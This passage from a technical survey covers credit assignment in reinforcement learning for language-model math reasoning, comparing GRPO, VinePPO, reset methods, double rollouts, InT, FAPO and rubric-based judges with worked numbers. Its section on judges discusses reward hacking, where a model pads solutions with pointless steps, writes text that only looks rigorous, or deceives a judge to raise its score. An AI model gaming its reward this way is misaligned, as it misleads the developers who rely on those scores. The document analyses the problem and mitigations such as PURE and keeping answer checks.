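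For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on wrong solutions gave first-attempt accuracy close to that of methods that train on both correct and wrong solutions, and it beat those methods when the model had 256 attempts. Training only on correct solutions also raised first-attempt accuracy, but the model's outputs became much less varied, and with more than eight attempts it did worse than before training.

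The difference was larger for Qwen3-4B, trained with its built-in reasoning mode off. After training only on wrong solutions, it solved 94.0 percent of MATH problems at the first attempt. Training with GRPO gave 93.9 percent, and the original model reached 94.5 percent with its reasoning mode on. Training only on correct solutions did not improve the model.

This happens because when training lowers the probability of one token, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose that after tripling the beans, the model writes "6 + 2" with probability 0.6, "6 × 2" with 0.3 and something else with 0.1. A penalty on "6 × 2" raises the score of "6 + 2" six times as much as that of the remaining options. This helps if the model already favors the right continuation, and both models were strong in mathematics before the experiment.

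Rewarding a token raises its probability and lowers that of every alternative, including good ones. A solution to Ken's problem can reach 6 pounds by tripling 2 pounds or by adding 4 pounds of brownies to the 2. Rewarding either route makes the other less likely, although both are correct.

Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which learns only from correct solutions, nearly matched GRPO in average accuracy on single attempts. This is compatible with the results above, because training only on correct solutions also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy. The harm from reduced variety appears when the model gets many attempts. In both studies, learning only from correct solutions improved accuracy quickly at first and then fell behind.

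Learning only from wrong solutions never directly rewards a spurious step in a correct one. The false claim about the brownies would lose probability, because 80 percent of the solutions containing it are wrong, compared with 30 percent of those without it. But a flaw that always leads to the right answer would never get a penalty and would gain probability as its alternatives lost theirs. Zhu and colleagues scored only final answers, so their experiments don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

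### Penalizing the sound steps of wrong solutions

Penalizing a whole wrong solution also penalizes its good steps. If every solution in the group starts with the same step, the opposing effects of the correct and wrong solutions on that step cancel, as in DPO.

The problem arises when a correct and a wrong solution express the same ideas in different words. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to count the odd primes less than 30. The answer is 9. A wrong solution lists the primes correctly and explains which ones to count, but then leaves out 29 and answers 8. The correct solution goes through the same stages in slightly different language. Because the model represents the two texts similarly, penalizing the wrong solution also lowers the probability of the correct one.

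To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update for one problem, recorded how much the probability of the correct solutions changed, and reset the model before the next problem. They tested three small models on problems with both correct and wrong solutions. On some problems, the correct solutions gained very little probability or even lost some. When they removed the penalties on wrong solutions, many of these correct solutions gained several times as much. Gains tended to be smallest where a wrong solution was nearly correct, or had the right answer in a format the checker rejected. This is the online counterpart of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in DPO.

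The theorem by Wen and colleagues doesn't account for shared parameters. If a model could adjust each solution separately, a positive average advantage for sound reasoning would guarantee that sound reasoning becomes more frequent. But a real model uses the same parameters for all solutions, so penalties on wrong solutions can offset some of the gain.

Removing all penalties for wrong solutions lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8 percent. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens in wrong solutions whose penalties would most lower the probability of correct ones. In the example with the primes, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". This raised the same model's average to 41.9 percent, and that of a model with 3 billion parameters from 33.9 to 36.3 percent. The gain for the larger model is weaker evidence,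 because its accuracy fell on two of the five benchmarks and most of the improvement came from one small set of competition problems.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use tools. It predicts the most damage when wrong responses resemble correct ones and when the model had assigned the wrong responses low probability.

Wrong solutions can also be more useful for training when they closely resemble correct ones. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plausible solutions with wrong answers, then used them as the rejected texts in DPO on models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. These solutions improved results more than ordinary wrong ones did. A nearly correct solution shows where the reasoning goes wrong, but it also contains the most correct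 steps, which a penalty can make less likely.

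## Step-level signals in online reinforcement learning

Developers can score individual steps by sampling continuations, which measures whether a step is useful, or by having a model judge whether the step is valid. Both methods give an algorithm like GRPO more information than one reward per solution, but only judging validity changes the training objective.

This follows from the fact that the advantages of a solution's steps add up to its reward minus the value at the start. Suppose that the policy μ writes the continuations and the policy π is in training. Averaged over the solutions that π produces, the sum is

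$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} A_\mu(x, y_{1:i})\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

where *J* is the probability of a right answer. Since *J*(μ) does not depend on π, the policy that collects the most advantage is also the one with the most right answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use this identity to prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing the best policy.

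They also prove that rewarding steps by their values, rather than their advantages, can lead to a worse policy. Padding is one possible cause. If the reward for each step were its value, a model could gain another 0.60 every time it repeated that the beans weigh 2 pounds, whereas the reward for repeating it would be zero with advantages.

Continuations can therefore make training faster and less noisy, but even perfect estimates would not discourage a spurious step that doesn't reduce the chance of a correct answer on the training problems. Betty's unused total of $200, for example, would have an advantage of about zero, though a judge could reject it.

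### Continuations from every step

PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplified, already tries to assign credit within a solution. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict the model's chance of success from any point in the solution. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) replaces this network with sampled continuations. For each solution in the training batch, it estimates the value after every step from nine continuations by the current model. The change in value across a step becomes the advantage of every token in that step. The model does not train on the continuations.

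In the flawed solution to Ken's problem, the false line about the brownies would get about −0.40, and the line that undoes its effect would get +0.50. GRPO would give both lines +0.82.

The researchers trained DeepSeekMath-7B and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, a version of DPO and repeated rejection fine-tuning. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. The comparison with PPO is especially well controlled because the two methods differed only in how they estimated values, and the researchers had tuned all the other settings for PPO.

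To see why PPO did worse, they estimated the true values with 256 continuations per point. They then sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether each method could pick the best one. For most of training, PPO's value network did little better than the 20 percent expected by chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more.

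Sampling made each iteration take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. Using nine continuations instead of one or three improved accuracy and overall speed, even though each iteration took longer.

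These savings depend on solutions being short. Sampling nine continuations from each intermediate point of an *n*-step solution takes about as much generation as 4.5(*n* − 1) additional solutions, because each continuation is on average about half a solution long. That is about 32 additional solutions when the original has eight steps and about 900 when it has 200.

VinePPO was also more accurate on test problems than the other methods at the same training accuracy, while repeated rejection fine-tuning overfitted near the end of training. We would expect this if better credit assignment kept the model from learning steps that only happened to work. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues scored only final answers, so the steps may not have been any sounder.

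### Restarting wrong solutions

Restarting each solution from only one point takes less compute. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tests two ways of choosing that point. Both methods sample four solutions to a problem as usual, then keep the opening of a wrong one and sample four continuations from it. Here the model does train on the continuations, which form their own GRPO group. The shared opening gets no credit or blame, so the update is based only on comparing the continuations.

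Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) restarts at a random step. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model receives its wrong solution with a note that the answer is wrong, and must identify the first step that it cannot justify. Training restarts just before that step. The model's judgment of validity determines where to restart, and continuations from that point are used to measure what works there.

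A theorem in the paper shows why the choice of restart point matters. Suppose that only a fraction *p* of the points a model reaches offer a clearly better next step. A method that could recognize these points perfectly would need about *p*² times as many samples as one that restarts at random points, and its guaranteed improvement per update would be 1/(2*p*) times as large. With *p* = 0.1, it would need about a hundredth of the samples and guarantee five times the improvement. The theorem covers only a single update.

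The researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The table gives some of the Qwen model's accuracies, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
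| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

None of the three methods made the model better at the kind of problem it was trained on. The large gains are in other subjects, so they are hard to attribute to better mathematical reasoning. The model may, for example, have become better at the step-by-step format that the method requires. Samanta and colleagues describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO, but with this model RRPO's random restarts achieved most of SRPO's gain on the last three benchmarks. In physics, the results for both reset methods also varied by 12 or 13 points between runs. The OLMo results are stronger evidence for choosing the restart point carefully, because on the same three benchmarks SRPO scored above GRPO and RRPO scored well below it.

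On programming problems, SRPO reached the same success rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster. The researchers also checked its choice of restarting points on these problems, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the reference. About half of the restarts came at or before the first error, while the rest came after it, so their continuations inherited the error. When the text before the restart was free of errors, at least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases, compared with 16.3 percent when it contained an error.

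SRPO processed only 8 percent more tokens than GRPO in this experiment, but training took about 1.5 times as long because the model has to finish a wrong solution before restarting it. Many restarts also taught the model nothing. Early in training, only 3.9 percent of continuations succeeded, and at that rate all four continuations from a restart fail 85 percent of the time.

Both methods restart only wrong solutions. A correct solution with a spurious step stays in the ordinary group, where all its steps get the same positive credit.

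### Was the answer already secured?

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, by Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), samples continuations of correct solutions as well. The researchers cut each solution after 90 percent of its reasoning and sampled eight continuations. If the reasoning had determined the answer by then, nearly all eight should reach the original answer.

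The experiment used two 30-billion-parameter models that reason at length. When the models rewrote the endings of short, correct solutions to hard problems, they reached the right answer as little as 74 percent of the time on average. Rewriting the endings of wrong solutions also led to right answers in many cases. Short solutions were the least reliable, whether right or wrong, which may explain why rewarding brevity often makes a model less accurate.

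In training, the share of successful continuations replaces the original reward. Here is an invented group of four solutions:

| Original answer | Successful continuations | GRPO advantage | Double-rollout advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 8 of 8 | +1.00 | +1.40 |
| right | 2 of 8 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| wrong | 5 of 8 | −1.00 | +0.41 |
| wrong | 0 of 8 | −1.00 | −1.24 |

The second solution looks like a lucky guess and now gets a penalty. The third had a promising start, so it gets a positive advantage. Because that would also reward its wrong ending, the program replaces the ending with one of the successful continuations before training.

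For the first 90 percent of the text, averaging the rewards of eight new endings mainly reduces noise. The original ending was itself one sample from the same point, so the expected reward stays the same and the estimate becomes more precise. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 and on two sets of programming problems.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, eight times the samples | Double rollouts |
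|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AIME | 89.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME | 87.8 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 91.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, programming | 70.0 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, programming | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 74.5 |

Sampling eight times as many full solutions brought no consistent benefit, so the gain doesn't come from extra sampling alone. The double rollouts only about doubled the computation needed for sampling, because each continuation covers just the last tenth of the reasoning. They also reached their best accuracy in no more training steps than GRPO. But Qian and colleagues used scores on these same benchmarks to choose which saved version of each model to report, which tends to inflate all the trained models' results. The differences are also small. The largest gain over GRPO, from 89.2 to 93.8 percent on AIME 2025, is less than one and a half problems in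 30.

The cut does not have to be at exactly 90 percent. Cutting at 50 or 75 percent also worked with Nemotron, but cutting within the first quarter made the model worse than before training. An early cut mostly measures how hard the problem is. At 99 percent, the text often already contains the answer, and most of the benefit disappeared.

This method can catch a guess made at the very end, but it doesn't detect how the model came to reach an answer reliably. Ken's false claim about the brownies comes early and the next line corrects it, so nearly all continuations from the 90 percent point would end in 16. The method could also miss a remembered answer, because if the model jumps to that answer whenever its reasoning stalls, the continuations will do the same.

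### Replacing the first wrong step

The remaining methods rely on judgment. In *InT* (intervention training; Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the model judges its own attempts with the help of a worked reference solution. After failing a problem, it compares its attempt with the reference, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement. This is easier than solving the problem because the model only has to spot where the two texts diverge. The researchers discarded replacements that gave away the final answer.

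They tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, had failed in all 128 attempts. The table shows its results when it continued from different points, with 32 continuations per problem.

| Text before the continuation | Successful continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Sound opening and the original wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| Sound opening only | 0.07% | 31 |
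| Opening and a replacement written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
| Opening and a replacement written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

Removing the error made almost no difference, since the model usually failed anyway. On problems this hard, restarting before the first error, as SRPO does, would give the model hardly any successes to learn from. The comparison also shows that the reference contributes a lot. A good replacement step probably supplies an idea the model lacked, so it helps more than the original step hurt.

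The model then trains by imitation on the correct opening and the replacement, but not on the rest of the solution. Also training on the rest cut the number of problems solved after this stage from 202 to 111 out of 235. InT's step-level training therefore happens before reinforcement learning, which is ordinary GRPO with rewards that depend only on final answers.

The table gives test results in percent. The last two benchmarks count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right.

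| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| GRPO | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Rewritten whole solutions, then GRPO | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

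The gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench that Yang and colleagues emphasize is relative to the untrained model, and plain GRPO accounts for almost 12 of those points. Their averages also include the reward on the training problems, where InT did best by far. On the four test sets alone, InT leads GRPO by 3 points on average.

In the table, imitating the reference solutions directly left the model worse than before any training, and having it rewrite its whole solution also did worse than GRPO alone. A replacement step is usually under 200 tokens, while a full solution is about 7,000, so InT changes very little of the model's own text.

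InT avoids training a separate judge. Yang and colleagues point out that one series of process reward models for Qwen required about three million sampled solutions and elaborate filtering. However, InT needs a reference solution for every problem, its final filter samples 32 continuations per replacement, and it applies only to wrong solutions.

### Lowering the reward for flawed solutions

*FAPO*, which measured flawed positives during training, also proposes a penalty for them. A judge examines each solution with a right answer, which gets a reward of 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed. Solutions with wrong answers get −1. GRPO then normalizes the rewards within the group as usual.

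Suppose a group contains two clean solutions, one flawed and five wrong. The average reward is −3/8 and the standard deviation is 0.86, so the flawed solution has an advantage of 0.375 / 0.86 = +0.44. With four clean, two flawed and two wrong, the average is +0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so each flawed solution has an advantage of −0.30. A flawed solution's advantage becomes negative once clean solutions outnumber wrong ones.

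| Clean | Flawed | Wrong | Advantage of a flawed solution in plain GRPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | +1.29 | +0.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.58 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

The researchers want this switch because they think flawed solutions help a model that mostly fails but hold it back once it has better solutions to learn from. They concluded this from the run in which they treated flawed solutions as wrong from the beginning.

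The last row of the table shows an advantage that the usual account of the switch omits. When every answer is right, plain GRPO learns nothing, but adding the penalty makes it favor the clean solutions. The first row shows a weakness. If the model never finds a clean solution, flawed ones get exactly as much credit as before. Because the switch depends on each group and not on the stage of training, flawed reasoning can be rewarded until training ends on the hardest problems, where flawed solutions are also most common.

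Mang and colleagues, who identified miracle steps, also rewarded the quality of the reasoning directly. Their rubric rewards come from a judge that compares the whole solution with a list of criteria written for that problem and scores it between 0 and 1. A solution that jumps to the right answer can therefore score far below one that derives it.

In tests of the trained models, a problem counted as solved only if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model rewarded for answers alone solved 26.7 percent (8 problems), and the model trained with rubrics solved 62.6 percent (about 19). Rubric training also made miracle steps 71 percent less frequent.

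With so many attempts, the measure is sensitive to lenient verdicts, because accepting a single flawed solution can change the result for a problem. The automatic judge, Gemini, missed about 3 percent of the solutions that people considered flawed. If a problem had 50 flawed solutions with right answers and the misses were independent, the judge would accept at least one 78 percent of the time. A model that produces more right answers has more chances to benefit from such a miss.

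Human annotations of the same two models show a smaller change. Flaws appeared in 38 percent of the answer-only model's correct solutions and, calculated from the counts, in 33 percent (152 of 456) of the rubric-trained model's, a difference that chance could explain. The number of correct solutions without flaws rose from 251 to 304. Rubric training may therefore have removed the most blatant flaw, the unexplained jump to an answer, while leaving many lesser ones. The rubric-trained model may also have solved harder problems, on which flaws are more common.

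### Judges that are too strict or too easy to please

An over-critical judge does the most damage when all the solutions in a group are sound. If FAPO's judge wrongly flags one of eight sound solutions, the rewards are seven 1s and one 0, and normalization gives the flagged solution an advantage of −2.65. Plain GRPO would have given all eight an advantage of zero. At Gemini's false-positive rate of about 17 percent, a group of eight sound solutions would contain at least one wrongly flagged solution 77 percent of the time.

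If these errors were random, they would mostly add noise. A consistent bias is worse because the model can learn to exploit it. For example, a judge that marks solutions down for being terse would teach the model to write longer ones, even if the short ones were sound.

During training, the model also produces many solutions, and the algorithm reinforces whatever the judge scores well, including text that merely looks rigorous. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the intended task. Yang and colleagues list reward hacking as a known problem with process reward models, and Qian and colleagues avoided these models partly because they would give the policy more opportunities to exploit the reward.

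Rewarding the sum of step scores can encourage a model to add irrelevant steps. Suppose a judge gives three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 2.1. Adding three true but pointless remarks that score 0.95 each raises the total to 4.95. Qian and colleagues describe a method called PURE, which uses the minimum of the future scores instead. The minimum stays at 0.3, so the extra remarks don't increase the reward.

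Keeping the answer check also limits the damage if a model learns to deceive the judge. Under FAPO's rule, the judge can only lower the reward of a correct solution. A model that deceived it completely would get the ordinary reward for right answers, but couldn't raise its reward for wrong ones. If the judge's score replaced the answer check, deceiving the judge could earn reward for wrong answers too.

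Judges can be useful despite these risks. When Uesato and colleagues trained on a reward model's scores in 2022, the share of flawed solutions fell by more than half, as judged by annotators who were independent of the reward model. If a study uses similar judges for training and evaluation, its results can't show whether the reasoning improved or only became more likely to score well with those judges.

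### Whether step supervision is needed at all

Jia and colleagues challenge the assumption that feedback on each step is much more informative than feedback on the outcome. They prove that a program can recover usable step rewards from the total rewards of complete solutions. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. The error in the estimated performance of a new policy is then at most of the order of

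$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of solutions, |𝓡| the number of candidate functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. *C* measures coverage, that is, how much more often the new policy takes any given step in any given situation than the policy that produced the data. Learning from outcomes therefore needs more data than learning from step rewards only by a factor that grows as a power of *H*, and not exponentially.

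The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same situation. A wrong reward function could score one step too high and a later one too low, so that the errors cancel in the total. But if solutions reach a situation in many ways and continue from it in many ways, the data will contain combinations in which the errors do not cancel.

The result depends on three conditions:

1. The data cover the situations and steps that the new policy will encounter.
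2. The true reward function is among the candidates.
3. The total reward is the sum of the true step rewards.

Coverage is a serious problem for language models. A model's situation is the entire text so far, so two solutions that differ in one word never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole solutions. Suppose a better policy takes each step of a certain solution twice as often as the old one. It produces the whole solution 16 times as often if there are four steps and about 10<sup>15</sup> times as often if there are 50. The favorable bound then becomes much weaker.

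Describing the situation more coarsely could restore the overlap. If the description of Ken's problem included only the current weight of the box, many solutions would overlap at 6 pounds, but it wouldn't show whether a solution got there by tripling 2 pounds or by a false claim about the brownies. The theorem concerns a fixed dataset, and online training also eases the difficulty because each batch comes from the current policy and one update doesn't move the policy far.

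Whether the second condition holds is hard to know, since nobody can list the reward functions that a large network is able to represent.

The third condition holds if each step's reward measures how much the step contributes to a right answer. Continuations and answer checks then carry the same kind of information, and VinePPO's advantage over PPO comes from using it better. This fits Jia and colleagues' suggestion that any gap between the two kinds of supervision is due to the algorithms. The condition fails if the step rewards measure validity. The answer checker gives Betty's solution full marks although one of its steps is false, and more answer checks would not distinguish it from a flawless solution. But validity scores that penalize the false step can't add up to the same total as a flawless solution's scores.
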